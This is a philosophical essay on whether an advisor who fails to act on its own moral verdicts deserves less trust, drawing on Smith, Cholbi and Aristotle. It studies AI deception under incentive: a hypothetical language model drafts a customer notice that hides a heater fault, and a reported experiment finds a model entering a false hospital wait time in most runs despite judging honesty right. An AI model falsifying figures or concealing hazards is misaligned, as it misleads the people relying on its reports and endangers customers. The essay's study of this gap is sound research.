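# What an advisor's failure to act on its own verdicts reveals about its moral competence

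## Verdicts, actions and the decision to defer

People take moral advice from friends, clergy, ethics committees and, increasingly, AI systems. Sometimes advisors do not follow their own advice. Philosophers have long disputed what this mismatch shows about the advisor, and researchers have begun to measure it in language models. A known mismatch may be a reason to stop listening to an advisor on moral questions, or it may have nothing to do with whether the advice is right.

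In a hypothetical case, engineers at a firm that sells electric heaters find that the thermostat in one product sticks, so the heater can scorch anything near it. The director asks a consultant whether the firm must tell its customers. She says it must, because people who do not know of the fault cannot protect themselves from it. A week later he asks her to write the notice to customers. Nobody tells her what to leave out, and the director will sign whatever she writes. Her notice thanks customers for their loyalty, offers a free inspection and does not mention the thermostat.

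In the AI version of this product-fault case, one employee asks a language model the question and gets the same answer, with the same reason. In a separate conversation, another employee gives the model the engineers' report, remarks that sales have been poor and asks for a customer notice. The model's draft offers a free inspection but doesn't mention the thermostat. Unlike the consultant, who remembers what she said a week ago, the model has no record of its earlier answer when it writes the notice. The complaint against it is therefore that its notice conflicts with the verdict it gave on the same facts, not that it ignored a verdict it had in view.

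A month later the director has a new question, whether the firm owes compensation to a family whose carpet burned. By now he has read the notice. Should he take the advisor's word?

### The terms

A verdict is an advisor's stated judgment about what is right or wrong to do in a case. A verdict–action gap is a mismatch between that verdict and what the advisor does, or is moved to do, when it faces the same choice itself. A verdict about someone else may not apply to the advisor. A consultant who says "The firm must tell its customers" is judging the firm, and might hold that the duty falls on the directors alone. *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* (Faraci and McPherson, 2017) limits its survey to judgments of the form "I ought to do this" and sets aside judgments about other people's behavior. In the product-fault case, the firm tells its customers through the notice, and the consultant decides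 what goes into it, so the judgment about the firm is close to a judgment about what the consultant ought to do.

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures gaps between language models' verdicts and their actions. In one scenario, a hospital employee named Dana has to report the quarter's average emergency-room wait. The true figure is thirty-eight minutes, but the state pays a bonus for averages below thirty, and that bonus funds Dana's job. In one call, the model reads about Dana in the third person and picks the option it judges right. In a separate call, it reads that it is Dana and chooses from the same options. The open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter thirty-eight, but as Dana it entered twenty-nine in 20 of 32 runs.

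Deference means adopting or acting on a verdict because the advisor gave it, without settling the question oneself. Philosophers disagree about how much authority the advisor's word should have. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes a view that Linda Zagzebski developed from the work of Joseph Raz, on which an authority's word replaces one's own reasons, so that one still has them in mind but no longer weighs them. Lackey rejects that view and prefers to treat experts as advisors. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) likewise holds that an AI system's output should add to a person's reasons without replacing them. A director who lets the consultant's word replace his own judgment has to decide whether the notice disqualifies her, while one who weighs her word along with everything else can give it less weight. Many philosophers also think there is something wrong with accepting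 moral advice from anyone, even an advisor who acts on her own verdicts. Sreenivasan denies this where the advisor knows what is right and the listener does not.

Reliability is how often an advisor's verdicts in a given domain are correct. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, makes it central to moral expertise, saying that an expert answers questions about right and wrong significantly more accurately than the average person. Lohmar adds that an expert should also do better than chance, since the average person might be so biased as to do worse. An advisor can be reliable without believing what it says. Lackey mentions a creationist teacher who accurately teaches that humans evolved from an earlier species but does not believe it, and a doctor too modest to believe her own sound diagnoses.

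Reliability is harder to check in morals than in medicine. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that we have no independent, uncontroversial way to check who is getting moral questions right. This may be why an advisor's conduct is such tempting evidence for someone like the director, who has the notice but no such way to check the advisor's moral verdicts.

Standing is the right to blame, demand or advise, and a speaker can lack it even when what they say is true. If the consultant later scolds a salesman for hiding a defect, he may reply that she of all people should keep quiet, even if he agrees that hiding it was wrong.

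Moral competence is the ability to reach correct moral verdicts, grasp the reasons for them and, on some views, act on them. The consultant reached the right verdict and gave a good reason for it but did not act on it. Cholbi reports that Julia Driver draws a related distinction between expert judges, expert practitioners and expert analysts. However, an analyst's insight into the nature of morality is more theoretical than a grasp of why this firm must speak up.

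Writers on AI disagree about whether moral competence includes action. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as the capacity to produce acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) limits it to evaluating and judging, and treats acting for moral reasons as part of moral agency. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a catalogue of model abilities, lists making a moral judgment, being motivated to stand by it and carrying it out under pressure as separate skills. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but the five abilities it tests all belong to judging: finding the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, giving reasons for them, combining them into a verdict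 and noticing what information is missing. An advisor could do well on all five and still fail to act on its verdict.

The definition of competence matters because people treat competence as a reason for trust. According to a paper in *Nature* quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, proof of an AI model's moral competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". If competence includes acting on one's verdicts, failing to do so counts against an advisor's competence by definition. Otherwise, someone has to argue that the failure is evidence of faulty judgment.

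### What can cause a gap

The notice does not reveal why the consultant left the fault out. Any of the following would explain it.

- She has no motivation at all to do what she judged right. She meant the verdict, and it leaves her cold.
- She had some motivation to name the fault, but her wish to keep the contract outweighed it, and on balance she thought the contract mattered more.
- She suffered from weakness of will, also called akrasia: she still thought that she should name the fault, all things considered, and gave in anyway.
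- Her verdict was insincere. She said what consultants are supposed to say.
- She changed her mind during the week.
- She did not recognize the notice as a case that her verdict covers. To her it was a piece of marketing copy.
- Different processes produce her words and her deeds, so that whatever settles her opinions about disclosure has little part in what she writes.

Even the person concerned may find it hard to say whether they misjudged the case or failed to act on their judgment. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (first published in 1992), Gioia (2013) describes working as recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s, when reports were coming in that the Pinto caught fire after low-speed collisions. He writes that before he joined Ford he would have argued strongly that the company had an obligation to recall the car, and that after he left he taught his students that it had. While he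 held the job, he twice voted against recommending a recall.

Gioia considers whether his values had been phony, the company had intimidated him, he had run a private version of Ford's cost-benefit analysis, or the organization had co-opted him. He settles on a more mundane explanation. With about a hundred recall campaigns open at once, he had learned to sort cases by set patterns. The Pinto reports did not fit the pattern for a recall, and the patterns did not include ethical considerations. He remembers no strong ethical overtones to the decision. He concedes that readers might find this account self-serving, and he is recalling events from long before. But he owned a Pinto throughout that period and sold it to his sister, which supports his account. He would hardly have done so if he had thought the car was a firetrap and kept quiet out of fear.

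### What an observer can tell

A change of mind is fairly easy to detect. The director can ask the consultant again, on the day she delivers the notice, whether the firm must tell its customers. Reblitz-Richardson similarly asks models for each verdict repeatedly and drops the scenarios in which the verdict changes.

The director can test for a failure of recognition by pointing to the missing thermostat. An advisor who had just not connected the notice with the verdict should correct the notice at once, though one who is embarrassed at being caught might do the same. Failures of recognition are likely when the important fact is buried in other material. Kilov and colleagues compared six leading models of the time with ordinary people. Every model did at least as well as the people on tidy, ready-made moral vignettes, but several did significantly worse at finding the morally important features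 in new scenarios that the researchers wrote to hide them among irrelevant details.

Removing the pressure can show whether a rival motive, or in a model's case an incentive in the prompt, changed the choice. Reblitz-Richardson gave every scenario a twin that replaces the incentive with mundane filler. In Dana's twin, with no bonus and no job at risk, the model no longer chose the false figure in most runs, so the incentive partly caused those choices. The twin also controls for a difference in response format. The model reasons in writing before it gives a verdict but has to act by replying with a single letter, and a hasty answer might differ from a considered one even without temptation. Since the twin uses the same two formats, haste alone cannot explain why the model chose the false figure less often.

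Other causes look much the same from outside. An advisor with no motivation to name the fault and one with very weak motivation both leave it out, and Faraci and McPherson note that a motive may be too weak for even the person who has it to notice. If the consultant wanted the contract more than she wanted to name the fault, only her own view of what she should have done on balance distinguishes weakness of will from an ordinary preference, and the director mostly has to take her word for what that view was.

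Her word also does little to show whether a verdict that doesn't move her is sincere. Faraci and McPherson suggest that when people's claims and behavior conflict, the behavior is arguably the better guide to what they really judge. But this inference relies on a general tendency of judgments to move people, so it is weakest for someone in whom that tendency may have failed. People also don't always draw it. Faraci and McPherson report that vegan philosophers often meet people who say they are convinced that they ought to be vegan but are just not motivated, and that the philosophers often take these people to be sincere.

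A single notice can't show whether an advisor's words and deeds come from different processes, but a long series might. If arguments that change the advisor's verdicts also change its notices, the two probably have a common source. If only the verdicts change, they probably don't. Observers can test a language model on hundreds of variations in the arguments, which nobody can do with a consultant. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that some justified choices from the low stages of a scale of moral development with reasoning from the high stages. Separate processes would produce this mismatch, but a single process that had learned to make its choices sound more principled might too.

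Many advisors never face the choices they advise on. A retired judge on a hospital ethics committee will not have to disconnect the ventilator, and a model that only answers questions will not have to send a customer notice. Such advisors have no record of failing to act on their verdicts because they have never had to act on them. If the director replaces the consultant with someone who has never had to write a customer notice, he does not know whether the new advisor would have written a better one.

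### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers disagree most about the advisor who seems to judge sincerely but is not moved at all. Internalists about moral motivation hold that judgment and motivation are necessarily connected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes a plain version of this view, on which nobody can sincerely make a moral judgment without some motivation to abide by it. On that version, a wholly unmoved advisor did not mean what she said. Rationalist internalism allows another diagnosis, because it holds that whoever judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational, meaning that her motives or intentions don't fit her own judgment about what to do. Externalists hold that a rational person can sincerely judge an act right and not be moved at all, because motivation depends on a further desire that most people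 have and some lack. Nearly everyone on both sides accepts that a person can be moved and still do something else, when a stronger desire wins or the will gives way, so failing to act on a verdict does not by itself refute either view.

The director still has to decide about the burned carpet, and his advisor was right about the thermostat but did not act on its verdict. Is that failure evidence that the advisor's next verdict is less likely to be correct, does it only take away the advisor's standing to tell others what to do, or does it affect neither?

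## The rationalist view: a judge who is not moved is irrational

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) contains the best-known version of rationalist internalism. Its central claim, which Smith calls the practicality requirement, is that if someone judges it right for her to do some act φ in circumstances C, then "either she is motivated to φ in C or she ...". Suppose the consultant in the product-fault case judged that she ought to tell customers about the thermostat, but had no inclination to do so when she wrote the notice. On Smith's version, unlike the plain version of internalism, she may have meant her verdict, but she is practically irrational because it didn't move her.

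Few people would knowingly take advice from someone irrational, but whether the director should trust her less about the burned carpet depends on the kind of irrationality.

### Smith's argument

Strandberg (2024) explains in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments* that Smith starts from three claims that seem to conflict. First, moral judgments express beliefs about objective facts. Second, a person who makes a moral judgment is motivated to act on it, unless something is wrong with that person. Third, beliefs can't motivate anyone without a separate desire. If the consultant's verdict is a belief, it is hard to see how it could be necessarily connected to what she wants.

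Smith's solution is that a moral judgment is a belief about what one would want under better conditions. The argument has four steps:

1. If an act is right for someone in her circumstances, she has a reason to do it.
2. What she has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational.
3. So if she judges that the act is right, she believes that she would want herself to do it if she were fully rational.
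4. If she believes this and has no desire to do it, her belief and her desires don't fit together, and that is a form of irrationality.

Full rationality means having no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and deliberating well enough that one's desires form a coherent, unified set. The consultant can be far from fully rational and still believe that a better-informed and better-ordered version of herself would want her to name the thermostat. If she believes this but doesn't want to name it, her desires fall short of what she herself believes they should be.

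Smith compares two people who both believe that they would want to do something if their desires were fully informed and coherent, but only one of them wants to do it. Smith says that this person has the more coherent psychology, "even if her belief is false". So by coherence he means a match between a person's desires and her beliefs.

He also treats the fully rational self as an advisor, not an example to copy. In his illustration, a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat badly wants to hit his opponent with the racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But his fully rational self, knowing the state he is in, would advise him to leave the court. Similarly, if the consultant knows she tends to give in when a contract is at stake, her fully rational self might advise her to let a colleague write the notice. She could then refuse to write it without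 going against her verdict about the firm.

Strandberg objects that this makes what is right for people depend on the desires they happen to have, so two people in the same circumstances might have different duties. If he is right, Smith has trouble keeping moral judgments objective. The director would also have to know something about the consultant's weaknesses before he could say she had failed to do what she judged right.

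### When a judgment changes

Smith's other main argument is that motivation tends to follow changes in moral judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Once Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible, we would expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. Smith thinks the best explanation is that the content of a moral judgment gives a rational person the matching motive.

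Externalists need some other explanation. Smith thinks they can only say that Jones has a standing desire to do whatever is right, and that her new belief redirects it. He objects that good people care directly about fairness or the welfare of those they love. He says that someone who cared about these things only because they were "the right thing" would have made a fetish of morality.

Externalists reply that a person can have both kinds of concern. David Copp suggests that a good person may be disposed to want whatever she judges right, without first wanting to do the right thing under that description. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argues that someone may first help a neighbor out of a general desire to be moral, and may later go on wanting to help without that desire. These replies weaken Smith's argument a good deal, because it requires that the desire to do right crowd out every other concern,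 and externalists have no reason to accept that it would.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows little about whether a judge's verdicts are accurate. Jones's motives follow her judgment whether it is right or wrong. If Thomson had talked her into a false view, she would have changed her behavior just as promptly.

### Korsgaard's version

Christine Korsgaard had already defended a similar position. David Hume and Bernard Williams had argued that pure practical reason, meaning reason that doesn't rely on any prior desire, can't be the foundation of morality because it can't motivate anyone. In *Skepticism about practical reason*, Korsgaard (1986) distinguishes doubt about whether reason alone can give us any guidance on what to do from doubt about whether it can motivate us. She argues that the second doubt always depends on the first. If reason does give such guidance, Hume's arguments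 can't show that it is unable to move rational people.

On her view, reasons must be able to move us insofar as we are rational, but we often aren't. So a reason that doesn't move someone may still be a reason for them, because they may just be failing to respond to it. Similarly, someone can believe that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off, and still fail to conclude that the match is off. We would say that they had reasoned badly rather than doubt the inference.

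Korsgaard's argument shows that the director can't conclude from the consultant's indifference to her own verdict that the firm had no duty to warn its customers. It doesn't settle whether the consultant is good at recognizing such duties.

### The amoralist, Patrick and the listless woman

The externalist David Brink uses the word "amoralist" for a rational person who makes sincere moral judgments but is wholly unmoved by them. He objects that internalists have to treat amoralists as impossible, although we seem able to imagine them. Brink thinks moral motivation depends on common human attitudes, such as sympathy, that some people could lack.

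Internalists often reply that the amoralist uses moral words only in what R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, like a criminal who tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong" because he wants a shorter sentence. But this doesn't fit the woman described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who works for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. She then decides she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, though she still thinks she ought to. She isn't depressed, and after twenty years she surely knows what "ought" means. Some internalists now say that her judgment counts as a moral one because her earlier judgments moved her. Smith would have to say that she is irrational. Even if she is, it would be odd to stop asking her what people owe to the poor, since she may know as much about it as she did before.

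Svavarsdóttir (2001) describes a man called Patrick, whose friend Virginia urges him to help some politically persecuted strangers. He agrees that he ought to help but couldn't care less. One explanation is that he sincerely judges that he ought to help and is not moved. Svavarsdóttir doesn't claim to prove that his judgment is sincere, but she argues that internalists dismiss this explanation before looking at the evidence, and that they owe an argument for doing so that doesn't already assume internalism. Her main target is a version of internalism that makes exceptions only for general disorders of motivation, which she explicitly doesn't attribute to Smith. But she also holds that moral judgments may fail to move someone who is fully rational and deliberating correctly, and Smith has to deny this.

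Johnson (2001) defends internalism by looking at Virginia instead. Virginia can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral, yet she keeps telling him about the cruelty these people suffer. Johnson thinks this makes sense only if Virginia takes moral considerations to have motivating force of their own. Svavarsdóttir replies that many of us give up on people like Patrick, and that those who persist may hope the details will affect him emotionally. Her reply is plausible, since people often describe suffering to someone in the hope of making him care, and they can do this without a theory of moral judgment.

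Wallace (2001) describes two ways to fill in the story. Patrick might accept that his duty gives him a strong reason to help and still not be moved, perhaps because he is depressed. He would then be irrational, because his motives don't fit his own view of his reasons. Or he might accept that he has a duty but deny that moral duties give him any reason to act. Wallace thinks this second Patrick is mistaken but not irrational in the same way, because his motives do fit his view of his reasons.

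Skorupski (2001) tries to show that the second position is hard to maintain. If Patrick has a duty to help and doesn't, he is to blame. But we can't reasonably blame someone for doing what he had most reason to do. So Patrick should conclude that he had most reason to help. Svavarsdóttir is not sure either step holds. Skorupski himself thinks Patrick could accept the conclusion and still ask what it has to do with him.

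The third objection comes from depression. Overton (1997) quotes an example from Alfred Mele, in which a woman has cared for her ailing uncle for years because she believes she is morally required to. Her husband and children die in a plane crash, and she becomes clinically depressed. She could seemingly still believe she ought to help her uncle but have no motivation to do so. Her case is a serious problem for the plain version of internalism. Smith's requirement allows for it, because he counts depression as a form of practical irrationality, along with weakness of will, apathy, addiction and compulsion. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* explains that many internalists have added similar conditions to deal with such cases.

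Mele also imagines a planet where people need a general desire to be moral before they act on any moral belief. A woman there loses that desire through depression. Lie detectors, brain scans and tests of her behavior all indicate that she still has her moral belief. Smith (1997) replies that we could just as easily imagine a woman who passes the same tests and isn't irrational. If Mele's story refutes the plain version of internalism, this one refutes Smith's version. Smith therefore advises internalists of both kinds to reject Mele's story, because it assumes that moral beliefs can't motivate without a general desire. Mele (1997) answers that a good argument about the nature of rationality could rule out Smith's woman without ruling out his own, but he would need to see that argument. He adds that, for all he knows, human beliefs about what we ought to do never produce a desire without the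 help of some motive that we already have. If so, a theory that requires more of moral agents would imply that none of us is one.

Others doubt that depression helps the externalist. *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation (2011)* argues that an imaginary case isn't enough, and that the listlessness must come from depression as clinicians know it. *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* argues that the externalist needs an assumption about all motivational states, including desires. If depression can stop even a desire from moving us, then a moral judgment's failure to move a depressed person doesn't show that the judgment needed a separate desire.

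*Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* says that some commentators have concluded the debate is a stalemate, because each side reports different intuitions about the same people. The director can't wait until the debate is settled, but he can suppose that Smith is right and ask what would follow for the carpet.

### From irrational to unreliable

On Smith's view, the consultant's verdict about the thermostat was a genuine judgment, and it was also correct. What went wrong came between the judgment and her motives. To conclude that her next verdict is less likely to be correct, the director needs a further premise:

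*The capacity that keeps a person's motives in line with her moral judgments is also one that she needs for making those judgments correctly, so a failure in the first task is a sign of failure in the second.*

Without this premise, he may learn nothing new from hearing that the consultant is "practically irrational". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Adina Roskies objects that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, then Smith's requirement is true by definition. In that case, calling the consultant irrational only restates that her verdict didn't motivate her.

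The word "irrational" can also cover too much. In Smith's sense, someone falls short of full rationality if she has false beliefs or can't properly imagine what it is like to have a heater scorch the carpet, and these failings would make her verdicts worse. But the argument for the practicality requirement shows only that an unmoved judge's desires don't match what she believes she would want if she were fully rational. Strandberg argues that Smith relies on two ideas of rationality here, and that they can conflict. If a person is wrong about what she would want with fully coherent desires, and comes to want what she believes she would, her desires then match her belief but may be less coherent. The director would be making a mistake if he inferred from a mismatch alone that the consultant had the failings that make verdicts worse.

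Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, calls the connection he had defended a "wide-scope local coherence requirement". It is local because it concerns only a belief and the desire that should go with it. It has wide scope because it rules out having the belief without the desire, but leaves open which to change. The consultant could meet it by coming to want to name the thermostat, or by ceasing to believe that she should. Her incoherence therefore can't show that her belief was wrong. *Moral Requirements Are Still Not Rational Requirements*, which criticizes Smith's theory, likewise separates the complaint that someone isn't moved by her moral judgment from the complaint that the judgment is false.

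Being coherent doesn't make anyone right, either. Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who have each thought hard about the other's arguments. One ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and the other with beliefs and desires based on what people owe one another. Each one's desires match their beliefs. Where they disagree about what to do, they can't both be right, and their coherence doesn't help us choose between them. Smith uses the example to explain why he now thinks an argument in his own book failed, the argument that ideal reasoners would all come to want the same things.

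On Smith's theory, a moral judgment is a belief about what one would want if fully rational. The consultant's reluctance to name the thermostat is therefore evidence against her verdict only if her present desires are a good guide to her rational ones, and a contract at stake is likely to distort them. Besides, the reason she gave for her verdict is a good one, whatever she now wants.

Overton comes closest to defending the missing premise. On Overton's account, a fresh intuitive moral judgment is an attempt to make sense of one's feelings about one's obligations, and it produces both a moral belief and a motive. Mele's depressed woman can remember what she used to think and work out what follows from a principle, but she can't make new intuitive judgments because she has lost touch with the feelings they depend on. Overton says this is why we wouldn't ask her for help with a moral problem.

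If Overton is right, the director should worry more about some questions than others. The consultant could still be trusted to apply a rule she learned long ago, such as that a firm must warn people of a danger it has created. The question about the carpet might need a fresh judgment, if the rules don't say what a firm owes for damage that an inspection might have prevented. The distinction is helpful, but Overton's main evidence is that we would be reluctant to consult a listless person, and that reluctance might be a prejudice, or might come from thinking that a person in her state shouldn't have to deal with our problems. The consultant also isn't listless in general, since she wrote a warm and competent notice that left one thing out.

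Even if judgment and motive start from the same source, something can go wrong later. Skorupski describes a driver who notices that he is low on petrol and thinks that he should stop at the next station. He sees the turning and drives past it. He judged correctly, but the connection between his judgment and his action failed, perhaps because he had been driving too long. So the premise has to include more than a common source. The part that failed must also be one that the person uses for judging.

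In more recent work, Smith ranks agents by several abilities, including how much they know about their reasons and how well their desires fit those reasons. An agent can be weaker in one without being weaker in the others. Perhaps these abilities usually go together in real people, but that is a question for psychology that Smith's requirement doesn't settle. Cholbi, in the tradition of Aristotle on practical wisdom, makes the stronger claim that motivation is part of moral expertise itself.

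### The judge who was moved a little

The practicality requirement applies most clearly to someone with no motivation at all. In an early statement of the problem in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Smith describes the motive that accompanies a moral judgment as "not necessarily overriding". If the consultant felt some pull toward naming the thermostat but wanted more to keep the contract, she met the requirement, even though her customers are no safer than if she had felt nothing.

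She might still be irrational for another reason. If she left the fault out through weakness of will, Wallace counts that as irrational because she failed to follow her own view of what she had reason to do. She didn't fail in this way if she thought disclosure was morally right but the contract mattered more. Strandberg notes that Smith doesn't always make clear whether he means one reason among others or the strongest reason overall, and that Smith seems to assume a rational person's desires are as strong as the corresponding reasons. On that assumption, a very weak desire to do what one has most reason to do would also be irrational. This goes beyond the practicality requirement, under which some motivation is enough.

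So the charge of irrationality is clearest against a consultant who felt no pull toward honesty at all, which is the case the director is least able to identify. He can't tell from a customer notice whether its author was slightly tempted to tell the truth. It is also unclear why the difference should matter to him, since a consultant who felt a faint pull and ignored it may be no better at judging compensation claims than one who felt nothing.

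### When the advisor is an AI system

Calling the language model in the product-fault case practically irrational in Smith's sense assumes that its verdict expressed a belief about what is right and that it has desires that could fail to match that belief. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that the large language models and reinforcement-learning systems of the time lacked mental states and so couldn't act intentionally. The argument doesn't depend on consciousness, which Semler considers unnecessary for moral agency, and Semler allows that an AI system could in principle be a moral agent. If existing systems have no beliefs or desires, the model has none that could fail to match, so it isn't irrational in Smith's sense.

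The charge of irrationality might not apply even to a system that has simple desires. Smith thinks that great white sharks, and perhaps some insects, have desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them. But they can't believe that they would be open to criticism for failing to do what they have reason to do, so he doesn't think they have reasons of the relevant kind. A language model can produce sentences about being open to criticism, but whether it believes them is part of the dispute.

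Smith's requirement is also hard to apply across separate conversations, because it is about a belief and a desire that the same person has at the same time. The model had no record of its verdict when it wrote the notice, so even if it forms judgments, it may not have made one about disclosure while writing. The same goes for the OLMo model in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, which gave its verdicts and made its choices in separate calls. Asking for the verdict and the action in the same conversation would come closer to the situation Smith describes, though the first answer might then influence the second.

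If the charge no longer applies, the model's verdicts may still be accurate or inaccurate. Semler treats accuracy as a separate matter, arguing that delegating moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even if their outputs are reliable, because what should be a moral action becomes mere behavior. Someone could accept that argument and still want to know how often the outputs are right, especially if a person will make the final decision.

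The director can partly test this without deciding whether the model has a mind. He can ask it about the carpet in fifty different wordings, some mentioning what compensation would cost the firm, and see whether the answer changes. A consistent answer could still be wrong, so he should also test the model on cases where people on both sides of such disputes agree about what the firm owes.

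## The view that being moved is part of moral competence

In *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*, Cholbi (2007) thinks that a moral expert must be motivated by her own advice. The traditional account requires only that she reliably give correct moral advice and be able to justify it, so someone could meet it and still be indifferent to what she advises. Under Smith's practicality requirement, a person unmoved by her own moral judgments is irrational, but under Cholbi's condition she isn't a moral expert, however good her verdicts are. Testing an advisor only on its answers leaves out this condition, because it assumes that correct verdicts are enough for moral competence.

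### The argument against the indifferent expert

The argument starts from what experts are for. *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) repeats a comparison from the earlier paper. Someone who doesn't meet the expectations of people who want to use moral expertise isn't a moral expert, just as a thing nobody can reliably sit on isn't a chair. We might admire someone who can recite π to many digits even if we never need the digits, but calling someone a moral expert expresses confidence in her advice.

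The next step concerns what people expect. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, report Cholbi's view that, other things being equal, we would not trust an expert who seemed unmoved by her own advice. Put together, the argument is:

1. Nobody is a moral expert who fails to meet the expectations of those who want to use moral expertise.
2. Those people would not, other things being equal, trust an advisor whose own advice leaves her unmoved.
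3. So an advisor whose own advice leaves her unmoved is not a moral expert.

The second premise plausibly describes how people react. The director in the product-fault case trusts the consultant less now that he has read her notice. But Cholbi also says that people mainly expect reliable advice from a moral expert, and an indifferent advisor might provide it. If she does, the director's distrust is a mistake and doesn't show that she lacks anything he needs. The argument therefore works only if her indifference is a good reason to doubt her advice.

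Like Smith's requirement, this condition is easy to meet. A consultant who felt some motivation to name the thermostat, but said nothing because she wanted to keep the contract, could still be an expert on this account.

### The credentials problem

One might expect Cholbi to recommend looking for advisors who practice what they preach. Instead, Cholbi argues that the people who need a moral expert can't identify one, and that this remains true even if every expert must be motivated by her own advice. He calls this the credentials problem. For the director, who doesn't know whether the firm owes the family for the carpet, it goes as follows:

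1. To know whether an advisor is a moral expert, he has to know whether her advice is correct in complicated cases like this one.
2. To know that, he needs the very moral knowledge that he lacks.
3. If he had it, he wouldn't need an expert.
4. Another expert could assess the advice, but the director would first have to know that this second person was an expert.

In other fields, people get around the problem by looking at track records, qualifications, reputation and agreement among experts. Bina and colleagues point out that these signs work only where people largely agree on how to measure success. The firm and the family may never agree on whether a settlement was fair. The same paper cites a survey of more than four thousand philosophers, almost half of whom thought that philosophers have both better analytical skills on moral matters and better knowledge of what is right. This self-assessment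 would hardly reassure someone who doubted philosophers' moral judgment. Dowding accepts that we should take advice on moral issues, but argues that the authority we give advisors doesn't rest on superior moral knowledge.

Adding motivation to the definition of moral competence doesn't help, because the director would still have to check that the advice was correct. Advisors can also be devoted to bad advice. For example, a consultant who thought that firms owe their customers nothing might live by that principle all her life.

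The condition could still help rule people out. If every moral expert is motivated by her own advice, an advisor who certainly isn't motivated by hers is not an expert. But a notice can't show the director that she wasn't motivated at all, and even if it could, he could disqualify her and still not know whether the family should get its money.

The problem may be less severe than Cholbi suggests. Cholbi himself thinks that nearly everyone knows the simpler moral truths, such as the presumption against deceiving or injuring people. The director could therefore test an advisor on simple cases and, if she did well, give her some credit on harder ones. People seem to do something like this with their friends. In *A Plea for Moral Deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) imagines someone whose poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview. His apartment is tiny, and he has no idea whether generosity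 requires him to pay for a hotel. He asks his friend Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, and she tells him that finding the cousin a friend's couch is perfectly good.

Sreenivasan stipulates that the man knows Gina is reliable. In real life he would probably have learned this by watching how she treats people, so her conduct would be his evidence that she is reliable. This helps Cholbi's side, since it shows why we might want advisors who act on their verdicts. But conduct is evidence of reliable advice only if people who act generously are also good at saying what generosity requires, which the director needs to establish.

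### Aristotle on practical wisdom

Aristotle demands more than Cholbi does. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he holds that nobody can be both practically wise and weak-willed, because a person has practical wisdom "not by knowing only but by being able to act". A weak-willed person can still be clever, which for Aristotle means being good at finding the means to any goal. He compares the weak-willed person to a city that has good laws but doesn't use them. On his view, feeling some pull toward honesty would not be enough to make the consultant wise.

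In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that making a mistake on purpose is better than making it by accident in a craft, but worse in practical wisdom. A carpenter who deliberately cuts a crooked joint may still be an excellent carpenter. If moral competence is practical wisdom, then the consultant's notice counts directly against her competence, whether or not her verdicts are reliable.

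Two details make Aristotle's view less damaging to her as an advisor. First, he reserves the plain term "weak-willed" for people who give in to bodily pleasures. Someone who gives in to the desire for money is weak-willed only "in respect of gain", by resemblance to the main case. Second, and more importantly, he recognizes an ability called understanding, which covers the same questions as practical wisdom but "only judges", whereas practical wisdom issues commands. People use understanding to assess what someone else says about a practical matter. The director wants somebody to judge whether his firm owes compensation, so understanding may be all he needs from her. Aristotle thinks understanding and practical wisdom usually belong to the same people. But his argument that the weak-willed lack practical wisdom relies on their inability to act, so it doesn't show that they lack understanding.

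Aristotle's explanation of weakness of will is more of a threat to her. Socrates thought that nobody acts against what he judges best, and that people who seem to do so are just ignorant. Aristotle replies that this contradicts the observed facts, but he agrees that something is wrong with the weak-willed person's knowledge. He says that people in the grip of a passion have knowledge only in the way that someone asleep, mad or drunk has it. Saying the right things doesn't prove that they know them, since drunks can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles, beginners in a science can string its phrases together before they know it, and actors can speak their lines.

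These comparisons suggest different faults. An actor doesn't have to believe his lines. A beginner may believe what he repeats without understanding it. A drunk may understand the verses well once he is sober. If the consultant resembles any of them, the director may have a reason to doubt her next verdict, but the reason depends on which one she resembles.

### Whether she believes her verdict

Suppose the consultant, like the actor, didn't believe what she was saying when she told the director that the firm must inform its customers. Her notice is some evidence that she didn't believe it, but her wish to keep the contract could also explain the notice.

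If the consultant didn't believe her verdict, it might still have been reliable, as the lessons of Lackey's creationist teacher are, depending on where she got it. If she was repeating her profession's guidance on dangerous products, the director received correct guidance. He should worry more about what she says about the carpet, because the guidance may not cover it, and she might then say whatever sounded professional.

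If she studied the engineers' report and secretly concluded that the firm could keep quiet, her private opinion could also be evidence against the verdict she gave, since an informed person would have disagreed with it. The director shouldn't give that opinion much weight in this case, because it would be convenient and the reason for telling customers is so plain.

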